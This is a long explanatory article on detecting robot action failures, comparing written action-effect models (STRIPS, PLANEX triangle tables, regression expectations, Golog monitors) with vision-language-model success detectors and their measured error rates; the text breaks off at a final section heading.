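# Detecting robot failures with vision-language models and with explicit models of action effects

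## What a robot needs in order to know that an action failed

Execution monitoring means checking, while a robot carries out a plan, whether the world is changing as the plan requires. Robots need it because an action can fail without the controller reporting an error. For example, a controller can complete its program for grasping a cup and leave the gripper empty. Without a check, the robot then drives to the table without the cup, and the rest of the plan is wasted.

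Researchers encountered this problem with the first robots that planned their own actions. Around 1970, the Stanford Research Institute had a battery-powered vehicle that could drive through rooms, push boxes with a bar and take television pictures. A program called STRIPS planned its sequences of actions. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described a separate program to supervise the execution of those plans, which was needed because an operation may not accomplish what the planner intended, sensor data may be inaccurate, and small mechanical errors occur during execution. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that any robot whose software cannot fully model its surroundings must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. In July 2026, two Google engineers, Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing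 Gemini Robotics ER 2*, still ranked knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics.

From the 1970s on, the usual way to detect a failed action was for programmers to write down what each action should bring about and have a monitor compare that list with what the robot sensed. Since 2022, many systems have instead used a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. They give the model images of the attempt and a question about whether the task succeeded or what went wrong. This change raises the questions of what failure detection lost when people stopped writing effects down, and what it gained in open-ended coverage, meaning the ability to notice failures that nobody had described in advance.

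### What should be true

To monitor its actions, a robot needs a statement of what should be true by now, a way to sense what is true, and a rule for deciding whether a difference between the two matters. Fritz (2005), in the survey *Execution Monitoring*, starts from a similar division in Bjäreland's 2001 framework, which consists of assessing expectations, assessing the situation and looking for discrepancies. Fritz added a step for judging whether the plan is still valid, and considered that step crucial.

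The statement of what should be true comes from an action model, a written description of each action's preconditions and effects. Preconditions must hold before the robot can carry out the action, and effects are the conditions that the action makes true or false when it works. Programmers write both with predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects, such as "the cup is in the cabinet". In STRIPS, as Fikes described it, an action description had a name, a list of preconditions, a list of statements to delete from the robot's model of the world, and a list of statements to add.

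A robot standing in front of a closed cabinet might have to fetch a cup from inside it. Its plan has four actions: open the cabinet, grasp the cup, carry it to a table, and put it down.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cabinet | Robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is closed; gripper is empty | Cabinet is open; cup is in view | Cabinet is closed |
| Grasp the cup | Robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is open; cup is in view; cup is in the cabinet; gripper is empty | Robot holds the cup | Cup is in the cabinet; gripper is empty |
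| Carry the cup to the table | Robot is at the cabinet; robot holds the cup | Robot is at the table | Robot is at the cabinet |
| Put the cup down | Robot is at the table; robot holds the cup | Cup is on the table; gripper is empty | Robot holds the cup |

*DKPROMPT* (2024), by Zhang, Altaweel and colleagues, uses a similar example, in which a simulated robot has the same preconditions for grasping, apart from its position. Each action makes the next one possible. The robot opens the cabinet only because grasping requires an open cabinet and a visible cup.

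From such a table a program can calculate an expectation, a condition that the monitor holds should be true at a given point of the plan. The rule, in the form that Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019) use in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, is

new state = (old state − statements deleted) ∪ statements added.

Before the grasp, the state contains "robot is at the cabinet", "cabinet is open", "cup is in view", "cup is in the cabinet" and "gripper is empty". The grasp deletes the last two and adds "robot holds the cup". If the robot now senses that the cup is still in the cabinet, there is a discrepancy, a mismatch between an expectation and what the robot observes. A monitor can check more or less of the calculated state, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues distinguish several kinds of expectation by how much of it they cover.

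No action model is complete. Fritz points to what John McCarthy in 1977 called the qualification problem, which is that nobody can state every condition on which an action's success depends. The cabinet may have a child lock, the cup may be stuck to the shelf, or the handle may be wet. A monitor that checks effects can still detect such failures, because a cup that has stayed in the cabinet contradicts the expectation whatever kept it there. But the monitor misses damage outside the listed effects. If the robot cracks the cup while taking it out, every predicate in the table still has its expected value.

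### What is true

Grounding means deciding from sensor data whether a predicate is true, and early monitors largely did not do it. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) described a planning system whose monitor assumed that new information already came as predicates. Such a monitor can reason correctly about "the cabinet is open", but another program has to determine from sensor data whether the cabinet is open.

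Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that tries to open a cabinet but gets the door only partway open, so the cup it expected to see is not in view. Whether "cabinet is open" is true then depends on the threshold someone chose for "open". "Cup is in view" is easier to judge, and in this plan it determines whether the grasp can go ahead.

A camera may also be the wrong sensor. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot waiter that picks up a mug. Some robots cannot easily confirm by sight that the gripper holds the mug, but they can easily detect that the gripper cannot close completely, which means that something is between its fingers. This evidence is indirect and does not identify the object, but a programmer who knows which effect to check can choose a sensor that suits it.

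### Whether the difference matters

Suppose the cabinet door swings shut behind the robot while it carries the cup away. The calculated state still contains "cabinet is open", which is now false, but neither remaining action depends on the door. If the cup slips out of the gripper on the way, a precondition of the last action no longer holds. If the robot had found the cup already standing on the table, the world would also have differed from the plan, but the goal would already have been met, so the sensible response would have been to stop.

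To tell such cases apart, a monitor needs a record of which later steps depend on which conditions. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) kept that record in a chart called a triangle table. The judgement is harder outside toy domains than in the door example. Fritz notes that measured quantities nearly always differ a little from predicted ones, and that most, but not all, unforeseen events are irrelevant to the robot's task. *Plan execution monitoring through detection of unmet expectations about action outcomes* starts from the observation that a robot's expectations are often probabilistic. If a grasp works nine times in ten, one empty gripper doesn't prove that the action model is wrong, though the robot still has to deal with the failed grasp.

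### Failures of execution and failures of planning

The failures above are actions that did not do what somebody intended, but a plan can also be bad from the start. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark built from recordings of robot attempts, defines an execution failure as an attempted action that does not produce the intended outcome, and a planning failure as an intended action that was already inappropriate before the robot moved. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between a planning error, which is a wrong breakdown of the task into subtasks, and an execution error, which is a subtask that the robot did not complete.

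The planning errors they list include a missing subtask, subtasks in the wrong order and subtasks that contradict each other. For example, a plan that sends the gripper into the cabinet before opening it has the wrong order. The execution errors include a gripper that reaches the right place but never closes, and one that closes slightly to the side of the object.

"Wrong object manipulated" belongs on both lists. Suppose a robot is told to pick up a cup and a picture shows it holding a glass. If the plan named the glass, the planner made the mistake and the arm did what was planned. If the plan named the cup, the grasp went wrong. The picture is the same in both cases, so one has to compare the plan with the instruction to tell them apart. Navasardyan and colleagues leave planning failures out of their benchmark and say that testing for them would mean evaluating against the action plan,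 which a recording does not contain.

An execution failure can also leave the world in more than one state. When a grasp fails in the simulation that Zhang and colleagues built, the object either stays where it was or drops nearby. The robot can try again at once if the object stayed in place, but retrying at the old spot is useless if it dropped. A robot that knows only that the grasp failed can't tell which of these happened.

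### From a question about an image to a yes or no

A vision-language model processes images and text as one sequence. The model that Pacaud and colleagues trained has typical parts. A visual encoder turns each image into a series of numerical vectors, a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces called tokens and gives each its own vector, and a language model predicts the answer from the combined series. To check an action, the model takes the overall task, a description of the subtask, and images from before and after the attempt, and outputs a 0 or a 1.

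To check an action with a vision-language model, a system has to turn the robot's instruction into a question. In *RADAR* (2026), a system that collects robot training data without human supervision, a language model rewrites a command to move a red object from a cloth to a table as "Is the red object on the cloth or the table?" A vision-language model then answers from an image taken after the attempt, and a last step reduces its reply, which may be wordy, to true or false.

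Other systems never read a reply at all. A language model produces text by giving every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would come next, and a program can take the scores of two tokens and ignore the rest. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, does this with "true" and "false". Call the difference between their scores, after a small fixed correction to each, *d*. The probability of success is then

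p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)),

where T is a constant, set to 0.9 in the released model, that controls how sharply the probability responds to the difference. If "true" leads by 1.8, p is about 0.88. If "false" leads by 0.9, p is about 0.27. For a plain verdict Chen cuts at 0.5. The choice of word is not quite arbitrary: *TOPReward* (2026), which reads success out of the same kind of score, uses "True" because it separated successful from failed attempts better than the alternatives, "Yes" among them.

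The 0.5 threshold is also a choice. With a higher threshold, the system accepts fewer failed attempts as successful but rejects more attempts that worked.

### Counting the errors

The two possible errors are a missed failure, where a failed attempt is judged successful, and a false alarm, where a successful attempt is judged failed. After a missed failure at the cabinet, the robot goes to the table without the cup. After a false alarm, it reaches into the cabinet again with the cup already in its gripper.

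*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on generating video of robots in action, used OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge. To check whether GPT-5 agreed with people, it tested the model on 100 real recordings that human evaluators had labelled, half of them failures. GPT-5 received the instruction and 32 frames for each recording. The following counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| | Judged failed | Judged successful |
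|---|---|---|
| 50 failed attempts | 45 | 5 missed failures |
| 50 successful attempts | 17 false alarms | 33 |

GPT-5 recognised 90% of the failures and 66% of the successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, was 0.78. A judge that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

With equal numbers of failures and successes, plain accuracy is the same 78 in 100, but with unequal numbers it can be badly misleading. Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B, a model trained specifically on robot failures, on 30 failed and 30 successful attempts. It recognised all 30 failures but only 2 of the successes, a balanced accuracy of 0.533, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its developers had reported an accuracy of 0.806 on their own test set of 960 failures and 244 successes. On that mixture, the rates that Navasardyan and colleagues measured would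 give an accuracy of 0.811, and answering "failed" every time would give 0.797.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about whether and how a monitor should use written effects. Some defend the action model and want the monitor to check stated effects, because a statement of what should be true also shows which later steps depend on it. Others would use a success detector, a model that judges from a recording and an instruction whether the robot accomplished the task, so that people don't have to describe every action. A third group keeps the written effects, turns each one into a question, and uses a vision-language model for the grounding, which the early monitors did not do themselves.

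## The case for written action effects

A monitor can check written effects, and their defenders say that they also help explain the plan. When every step lists its preconditions and effects, the plan contains the reason for each step, and a program can use those reasons to calculate which surprises matter and what the robot should do next. PLANEX, an early program of this kind, supervised STRIPS plans on Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's robot vehicle.

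Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, listed what PLANEX had to establish at every step: whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part of it still had to run, and whether the robot could run that part in the current state of the world. Making a new plan after every action would have avoided many of these problems, but they judged that it would take too much computation. On their computer, STRIPS took more than twelve minutes to find a seven-action plan without using stored plans.

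### The triangle table

PLANEX took the reasons for each step from a triangle table. The table has one row for each action and a last row for the goal. Its first column contains conditions that were already true when STRIPS made the plan, and each action has a further column for the conditions it adds. A condition's column therefore shows where it comes from, and its row shows which step needs it. This is the table for fetching the cup, where the goal is "cup is on the table":

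| Needed by | True at the start | Added by opening | Added by grasping | Added by carrying | Added by putting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the cabinet | Robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is closed; gripper is empty | | | | |
| 2. Grasp the cup | Robot is at the cabinet; cup is in the cabinet; gripper is empty | Cabinet is open; cup is in view | | | |
| 3. Carry the cup to the table | Robot is at the cabinet | | Robot holds the cup | | |
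| 4. Put the cup down | | | Robot holds the cup | Robot is at the table | |
| 5. Goal | | | | | Cup is on the table |

"Robot holds the cup" appears twice because both carrying the cup and putting it down depend on it. "Cabinet is open" appears only in the row for the grasp, so no later step depends on the door being open. The table follows the form that Fikes used in 1971, which lists only the conditions that some step needs. The 1972 version also listed the effects that no step needs, and marked the needed ones. STRIPS produced the entries as a by-product of planning, because it had to prove each action's preconditions and kept the statements it used in the proofs.

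PLANEX determines whether the robot can start the plan at a given step by using a part of the table called a kernel. The i-th kernel consists of row i and all rows below it, restricted to the columns left of action i's column. It contains every condition that the steps from i onward need but do not produce themselves. Kernel 3, for example, covers the rows for carrying, putting down and the goal, and the columns for the start, opening and grasping. It contains "robot is at the cabinet" and "robot holds the cup". Putting the cup down also requires "robot is at the table", but the kernel omits this condition because carrying the cup will make it true.

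| Kernel | Conditions | Action if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cup is on the table | None: the task is complete |
| 4 | Robot is at the table; robot holds the cup | Put the cup down |
| 3 | Robot is at the cabinet; robot holds the cup | Carry the cup to the table |
| 2 | Robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is open; cup is in view; cup is in the cabinet; gripper is empty | Grasp the cup |
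| 1 | Robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is closed; cup is in the cabinet; gripper is empty | Open the cabinet |

Fikes stated that if everything in kernel i is true in the robot's surroundings, and the actions have the effects their descriptions list, then the robot can execute the steps from i onward and will complete the task.

### One rule for progress, luck and failure

At each step PLANEX tests the kernels from the highest number down. As soon as it finds one whose conditions are all true, it executes the matching action and starts again from the top. If the goal kernel is true, it stops. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS for a new plan.

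Suppose the robot finds the cabinet already open and the cup in view. A monitor that only checked the first action's preconditions would report a problem, because "cabinet is closed" is false. PLANEX finds that kernel 2 is true and skips to the grasp. If the gripper misses and the cup stays on the shelf, kernel 2 is still true, so the robot grasps again. If somebody has put the cup on the table in the meantime, kernel 5 is true and the robot stops.

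Suppose the cup slips out of the gripper just as the robot reaches the table. The robot isn't at the cabinet, it isn't holding the cup, and the cup isn't on the table, so every kernel is false. PLANEX then gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, so the new plan only has to lead back to some point in the old one. If the robot has an action for picking things up from the floor, that one action makes kernel 4 true and the old plan can continue.

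Sometimes PLANEX could get around an obstacle without calling STRIPS, because Fikes and colleagues had replaced the names of particular doors, rooms and boxes in the plan with variables. In one experiment, Shakey was to drive from one room through a second into a third, but a box was blocking the door to the third room. PLANEX found other values for the variables that made the first kernel true, and sent Shakey from the second room through a fourth into the third.

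The table also reduces the number of tests. "Robot holds the cup", in the row for putting the cup down, belongs to both kernel 3 and kernel 4, so if it is false, PLANEX rules out both kernels with one test. This was important because each test was a call to a theorem prover.

The rule works badly when an action description is wrong. Fritz pointed out that PLANEX may then repeat the same action forever. If the cup is glued to the shelf, kernel 2 is true after every failed grasp, so the robot keeps grasping. Fikes and colleagues recognised a version of this problem. They wrote that if an action regularly fails to produce a listed effect, the system should delete the effect from the description, restrict the preconditions to cases where the effect does occur, or change the routine that carries out the action. They had no algorithm for any of this. A limit on the number of attempts would end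 the loop, but the table doesn't contain the information needed to calculate a sensible limit.

### How much to check

After the grasp, kernel 3 requires only two conditions, but a robot's model of the world usually contains many more statements. Shakey's typically had about 160. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues distinguish kinds of expectation that differ in how many of these statements a monitor checks. Below, pre(i) stands for the preconditions of action i, and add(i) for the statements the action adds.

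Immediate expectations are the effects of the last action together with the preconditions of the next one. State expectations are the whole calculated state: everything that was true at the start, updated with the deletions and additions of each action so far. Informed expectations use the same updates but begin with the empty set, so they cover only what the plan's own actions have brought about. Regression expectations work backwards from the goal:

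reg(i−1) = (reg(i) − add(i)) ∪ pre(i),

where reg(n), the set after the last action, is the goal. Goldilocks expectations also work backwards, but they begin with the final set of informed expectations in place of the goal.

For the cup plan, regression gives:

- reg(4) = {cup is on the table}
- reg(3) = {robot is at the table, robot holds the cup}
- reg(2) = {robot is at the cabinet, robot holds the cup}
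- reg(1) = {robot is at the cabinet, cabinet is open, cup is in view, cup is in the cabinet, gripper is empty}
- reg(0) = {robot is at the cabinet, cabinet is closed, cup is in the cabinet, gripper is empty}

To get from reg(3) to reg(2), for example, one removes "robot is at the table", because carrying the cup adds it, and inserts the two preconditions of carrying. The five sets are the five kernels. Fritz noticed that a kernel is exactly the regressed goal, and remarked that the 1972 authors either had not realised this or had not mentioned it. STRIPS produced the kernels while planning, but one can calculate them by regression afterwards, for a plan from any source.

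To see how the kinds differ, add an irrelevant fact to the starting state, such as "a chair is by the window". Just after the grasp, a monitor would then require the following:

| Kind of expectation | Conditions after the grasp and before carrying the cup |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Robot holds the cup; cup is not in the cabinet; gripper is not empty; robot is at the cabinet |
| State | Robot holds the cup; robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is open; cup is in view; chair is by the window |
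| Informed | Robot holds the cup; cabinet is open; cup is in view |
| Regression | Robot holds the cup; robot is at the cabinet |
| Goldilocks | Robot holds the cup; robot is at the cabinet; cabinet is open; cup is in view |

If somebody moves the chair, only the monitor with state expectations reports a discrepancy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues make the same point with an agent that encounters unexpected mud. State expectations trigger an alarm, and perhaps replanning, even if the mud is nowhere near the agent's route. Informed expectations leave the mud out because none of the agent's actions involved it. Informed expectations can still cause needless alarms about things the robot did change. If the cabinet door swings shut after the grasp, informed and Goldilocks expectations both produce a discrepancy, but regression expectations do not.

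Immediate expectations look almost as economical as regression in the table because each step of the cup plan depends mostly on the step before it. In another example from the same paper, an agent has to turn on several beacons. After it turns one on and moves to the next, an opponent turns the first one off. The first beacon being on is neither an effect of the latest action nor a precondition of the next, so an agent with immediate expectations finishes its plan without detecting the change. State expectations include "the first beacon is on" until the end of the plan.

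An agent that checks only immediate expectations can therefore finish with its goals unmet. Checking any of the other four kinds guarantees that the goals hold when the agent stops, except that informed expectations do not protect a goal that was already true at the start, since no action added it. Regression expectations are the smallest sufficient set, because if any one of them were false, some later action could not run or part of the goal would be missing. They therefore need the least sensing, and state expectations need the most.

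Regression works only with a complete plan and a stated goal. Some planners break a task into smaller tasks, and nobody specifies which of the final conditions count as success. Goldilocks expectations are meant for such plans. They include every lasting effect, even the one on the cabinet door, because any of these effects might be part of the goal. Informed expectations work even for an agent that is still planning while it acts.

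The definitions extend to some quantities and some uncertain actions. If an agent expects to have between 40 and 50 litres of fuel and the next drive uses 5, it expects between 35 and 45 afterwards, and a reading outside that range is a discrepancy. When an action has two possible outcomes, a condition that later steps need after only one of them gets a weight of 0.5. The monitor reports a discrepancy if any condition with a weight of at least 0.5 is false. This weighting treats the two outcomes as equally likely, which is inaccurate for a grasp that works nine times in ten.

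Muñoz-Avila and colleagues had no definition for actions that run at the same time, or for environments the agent can only partly observe. The second gap affects the cup plan at its first step, because reg(0) contains "cup is in the cabinet" and no camera can confirm this while the door is closed. Other monitors take their expectations from background knowledge, statistics on earlier runs or temporal-logic formulas, while the five kinds of expectation here need only the action descriptions, the starting state and the goal.

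### Monitoring a program

PLANEX supervises a fixed sequence of actions. Robot programmers also want loops, procedures and choices that the robot makes during execution. *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs* (De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski, 1998) described a monitor for programs with these features written in Golog, a language based on the situation calculus. The situation calculus is a logic in which a situation is the history of all actions so far, and Do(δ, s, s′) means that program δ, started in situation s, can finish in situation s′.

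After every step, the monitor checks whether an outside event has changed the situation from s to s′. It counts the event as relevant if

there is no s″ such that Do(δ, s′, s″),

where δ is the rest of the program. In words, the event is relevant if the rest of the program can no longer run to its end. The programmer has to append the goal to the program as a final test, so a program that reaches its end has also reached its goal. After an irrelevant event the robot continues with δ. After a relevant one, the monitor searches for the shortest sequence of actions p that would allow δ to finish, and the robot executes p and then δ.

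De Giacomo and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that builds a tower of lettered blocks spelling either "rome" or "paris". No block has a P, so it builds "rome". Between steps, a person at the keyboard moves blocks around. The first disturbance covers some blocks, but enough useful ones remain free, so the monitor changes nothing. The second leaves all three O blocks covered. The monitor inserts one action, which moves an R from the top of an O to the table, and the program resumes. Later the person piles three blocks on the O that the program needs next, and the monitor inserts three moves to clear them. The tower program contains no instructions for dealing with disturbances.

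Unlike PLANEX, this monitor cannot take advantage of helpful events. If somebody put the cup on the table while the robot was opening the cabinet, PLANEX would find kernel 5 true and stop. The Golog monitor would find that the grasp can no longer run and would look for actions that make it possible again, which might mean taking the cup back to the cabinet. De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledged this weakness, writing that their recovery procedure assumes every event is malicious unless it is neutral.

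If a monitor is defined entirely in logic, people can state, and in principle prove, what it will do. One such property is that after every event of a specified kind, the monitor finds a new program that can end in a situation where a required condition holds. A stricter version requires the condition to hold however the new program ends. De Giacomo and colleagues formulated these properties but left techniques for proving them to later work.

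### Whether the plan is still the best one

After a surprise, a plan can still lead to the goal but no longer be the best way to reach it. In *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, Fritz and McIlraith (2007) first generalised the PLANEX method. They defined a plan as valid in a situation if each action's preconditions will hold when its turn comes and the goal will hold at the end. They then proved that their version of PLANEX executes action i exactly when the plan from i onward is valid in the actual situation and the plan from any later action is not. The proof applies to any action language in which one can calculate regression.

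Fritz and McIlraith were mainly interested in plan cost. They had worked with robots that play football, which typically observe the state of the game ten times a second and have to decide each time whether to keep the current plan. To judge whether a plan still has the lowest cost, a monitor has to compare it with alternatives. The planner has already evaluated many of these during its search, and normally discards them. Their method keeps them and regresses the cost of each one to the current step, which gives a formula in terms of what is true now.

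One of their examples is an agent that drives to a market, buys some goods and takes them to a depot. The cost of a plan is

cost so far + drive to the market + (quantity × price) + drive to the depot.

Suppose driving to the nearer market costs 10 and each item there costs 3, while driving to the farther market costs 20 and each item costs 2. Five items would cost 25 in total at the nearer market and 30 at the farther one, so the nearer market is better. If the order rises to fifteen items before the agent leaves, the totals become 55 and 50, and the agent should switch to the farther market. The monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed condition, so it ignores a price change at a third market that appears in none of them. It triggers replanning only if a feasible alternative has become cheaper.

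Fritz and McIlraith tested this on simulated shopping problems with 2,574 disturbances. For each one they either multiplied a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or reversed the truth value of a condition. In 1,785 cases the monitor confirmed that the current plan was still optimal, and in 105 the plan had become invalid. In the other 684 the monitor triggered replanning, and in 340 of those the planner found that the old plan was still optimal. This happens because passing the monitor's test is sufficient but not necessary for optimality, so a plan that fails may still be optimal. The old plan remained optimal in 2,125 cases overall, or 83%. That share depends on how they generated the disturbances, and it may differ for real robots. The monitor was on average 209 times faster than planning from scratch, and slower in only 8 cases.

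*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (2019) describes a way to find poor steps without this logical machinery. After each observed action, the method estimates how far the agent still is from the goal and whether the action brought it closer to its landmarks, which are states the agent must pass through on the way. These estimates show which actions are probably not part of an optimal plan.

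### Where the predicates come from

All of these monitors need another program to supply their predicates. PLANEX proves its kernels from the robot's internal model of the world. If a grasp fails but the model contains "robot holds the cup" because the grasp was supposed to make it true, PLANEX correctly proves kernel 3 from the model, and the robot drives away with an empty gripper.

For the half-open cabinet, PLANEX's next step depends on the threshold for "open". If the perception program classifies the door as closed, kernel 1 is true and the robot tries to open the door again. If it classifies the door as open, kernel 1 is false. Kernel 2 is also false because the cup is not in view, so the robot asks for a new plan.

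Fikes worked through a run in which the model is wrong from the start. The task is to push three boxes together. The model gives the wrong location for the first box, which is already next to the second. It also omits another box and lists a closed door as open. On its way to the supposed location of the first box, the robot bumps into the omitted box. The driving routine backs up a little, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. PLANEX tests the kernels again and repeats the action. This time the robot arrives, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the location of the first box. PLANEX can now prove that the first two boxes are together, so it skips the step of pushing them. When the robot reaches the closed door, the driving routine corrects the model again. No kernel is now true, so STRIPS plans a detour through two other doors.

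PLANEX responds well each time, but the driving routines supply every correction to the model. Shakey's builders divided the work this way on purpose. Nilsson (1984), in *Shakey the Robot*, a collection of the project's reports, explains that each action routine had to update a small set of basic predicates, such as the robot's position. Every other statement was stored with a record of the basic predicates it depended on. When a program next requested "robot is next to the box" after the robot had moved, the system found that the old position was gone and deleted the statement. The model also contained error estimates for the robot's position and bearing, kept in separate predicates so that they would not complicate planning.

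Shakey's builders also made perception easier. The boxes and wedges in its first environment had plain red, grey or white surfaces, and the lighting produced almost no shadows. The team had decided at the beginning not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition. They considered vision one of the most important problems in the field, but thought research on it could continue independently while they worked on planning and control. After some experience with real images, they described their first step towards general vision as "very small indeed".

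Wilkins also set perception aside to concentrate on what to do after a discrepancy, though he acknowledged that the predicates his planning system SIPE assumed are difficult to generate from sensor data. As Fritz describes it, SIPE records how long each action's effects have to last, for instance until a particular later action has run, and marks the assumptions behind the plan. When a discrepancy affects something the plan still needs, SIPE has eight rules for changing the plan, which often preserve much of it. SIPE hands any subgoals the rules leave open back to the planner. *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) kept the assumption about predicates. *High-Level Planning In A Mobile Robot Domain* (Wilkins, 1986) applies SIPE to an indoor mobile robot and describes a way of connecting the planner to the robot's lower-level routines, though most of the paper is about the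 difficulties of representing the robot's world in SIPE.

De Giacomo and colleagues assumed even more: that the robot observes every outside action as it happens. Fritz objected that this avoids diagnosis, the problem of working out which events produced the observed state. De Giacomo and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that a robot does not see the dog eat the sandwich and only finds the sandwich gone. They therefore invented one fictitious action for each predicate, whose only effect is to change that predicate's truth value. The robot compares the predicates it senses with those it expected, and treats each difference as if the corresponding fictitious action had occurred. The robot then no longer needs to sense events, but it still needs to sense predicates, such as whether the sandwich is on the table.

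Fritz and McIlraith also assumed that some other method, such as state estimation, supplies the actual situation, so their tests gave the monitor correct information about every disturbance. The demonstration with the lettered blocks did the same, with a person typing in the disturbances. Neither experiment measured what happens when some predicates are wrong.

A regressed plan makes perception easier because it lists the conditions that matter at each step. A robot with limited sensing can use this list to decide where to look. Before carrying the cup, for example, it only has to check that it is at the cabinet and holding the cup. Checking fewer conditions also leaves less room for error. If a perception program gets each condition right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both of these right about 90% of the time. With a state description of forty conditions, it would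 get them all right only about 13% of the time.

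## The case for asking a vision-language model whether the task succeeded

Each condition on a list needs its own perception program, and each new task needs another list. Researchers who favour success detectors would drop both the lists and the programs. They argue that the instruction already describes the goal and the images show the result, so one model can compare the two for any task that can be described in words.

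*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods for scoring robot behaviour, argues that asking a vision-language model saves engineers work. Engineers who specify success by hand have to do it again for every task. For putting a bowl on a plate, they might define a distance to the plate and also require that the bowl rests on it and the gripper is open. A modern policy, a learned controller that turns observations into robot movements, can attempt many different tasks, and each one adds to the engineers' work. A model that takes the instruction as an input needs no new code for a new instruction.

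Some outcomes are also hard to recognise, even though they are easy to name. The examples that Hansen and Xu give for their Google model include tightening a light bulb and tying a trash bag. It is easy to write "bag is tied" into an action model, but building a program that recognises a tied bag in camera images, for any bag and any knot, would take research. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), the announcement of an earlier model in the same series, adds that objects may hide one another, the light may be poor and the instruction may be ambiguous. It argues that coping with this takes broad knowledge of the world as well as good perception.

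### From a recording to a retry

Most systems first reduce the recording to a few images. Pacaud and colleagues use images from before and after each subtask, and *OSCAR* spreads its frames evenly over the attempt. Chen takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from every other camera. Including earlier frames can help. On robots and laboratories new to Chen's model, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one in 89% of random pairs, compared with 78% with only the last frames. The image format also matters. Pacaud and colleagues measured an accuracy on executions of 0.83 with separate images and 0.74 when they pasted all camera views into one large image.

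The system then turns the task into a question. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used a template to produce questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" Their model answered yes or no. Chen's program derives a probability from the scores of two words. *OSCAR* requests a short record with a verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Pacaud and colleagues have their model write out its reasoning before the verdict. This raised accuracy on executions from 0.80 to 0.83, but each answer took 4.3 seconds instead of 0.68. A version trained on written reasoning that answered directly reached 0.81 without being slower.

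If the model answers "yes", the robot starts the next step. If it answers "no", the system of Pacaud and colleagues either repeats the movement or makes a new plan, with the model's reasoning as a hint, and it retries up to three times. A "no" doesn't indicate how many retries to allow, and neither does a triangle table.

### What the name of the task has to supply

In this procedure, nobody writes down that the robot should be holding the cup after the grasp. To judge the grasp correctly, the model has to infer this from the words "grasp the cup", because otherwise it has nothing to compare the last image with.

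A vision-language model can easily judge whether a grasp succeeded, because people have photographed and described so many held cups. This is a good argument for the approach, since writing the effect down again seems unnecessary. "Open the cabinet" is harder to judge because the name of the action doesn't mention the cup that the robot needs to see. If the door stops halfway, the model can reasonably answer that the cabinet is open while the cup is still hidden. Its threshold for "open" depends on what the people who labelled the training videos accepted as open, which engineers can't look up. They can add the missing condition, that the cup is visible, to the question, as systems that combine questions with written effects do.

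Du and colleagues had to supply part of the expectation themselves by choosing how the model's answers determined success. For robot tasks, they counted an attempt as successful only if the model answered "no" for the first clip and "yes" for the last. This rule is close to the definition of an effect. In a simulated household, where a task might be to hit a candle with a pillow, they accepted a "yes" for any clip, because the last images might not show that the robot had hit anything.

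### Success feedback in Inner Monologue

Recent work began with robots that used a language model as the planner. Early planners picked one skill after another from a library and assumed that each had worked. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added a report on the result to the text from which the language model chose the next skill. If a detector found that the last skill had failed, the report was "success: no", and the language model could repeat the skill or choose another.

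Their detectors compared object positions with set thresholds and did not yet answer questions. In simulation, a program read the true positions of the objects and reported success if the moved object was within 4 cm of its target and higher than it. On a real table, an object detector located the objects, and a program allowed an error of 3 cm for stacking blocks, and 10 cm for sorting food because some of the food could roll around on the plate. Someone had to write the expected effects and pick the thresholds by hand for these checks, which is the work that a general detector is meant to save.

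Huang and colleagues used a detector closer to today's for a robot in an office kitchen. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable vectors, to estimate the probability of success from the first image, the last image and the name of the skill. To reduce missed failures, they trained a second model to predict which skill the robot had performed. The system accepted a predicted success only if this second prediction matched the intended skill.

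In 120 kitchen runs, the robot completed 31% of the tasks without feedback, 49% with success feedback, and 60% when people also supplied a list of the visible objects. The gain was largest where people deliberately disturbed the robot, with success feedback raising the completion rate on drawer tasks from 0 to 44%. On the real table, the rate was 40% with success feedback alone, 45% with an updated list of objects alone, and 90% with both, though with only ten runs per task. The planner evidently needed information about the objects in front of the robot as well as about whether the last action had worked.

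Judging one action at a time had a weakness on the simulated table. In one variant, the language model first wrote a list of goals, such as one block being on top of another, and after each action a program reported which goals were met. When the task was to stack all the blocks, the robot succeeded in 26% of runs with this list and in 10% with a verdict on the latest action only. A later move can knock over a tower the robot has already built, and a verdict on that move alone need not mention the tower. For the same reason, immediate expectations miss the beacon that an opponent has turned off.

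### Success as a question about a video

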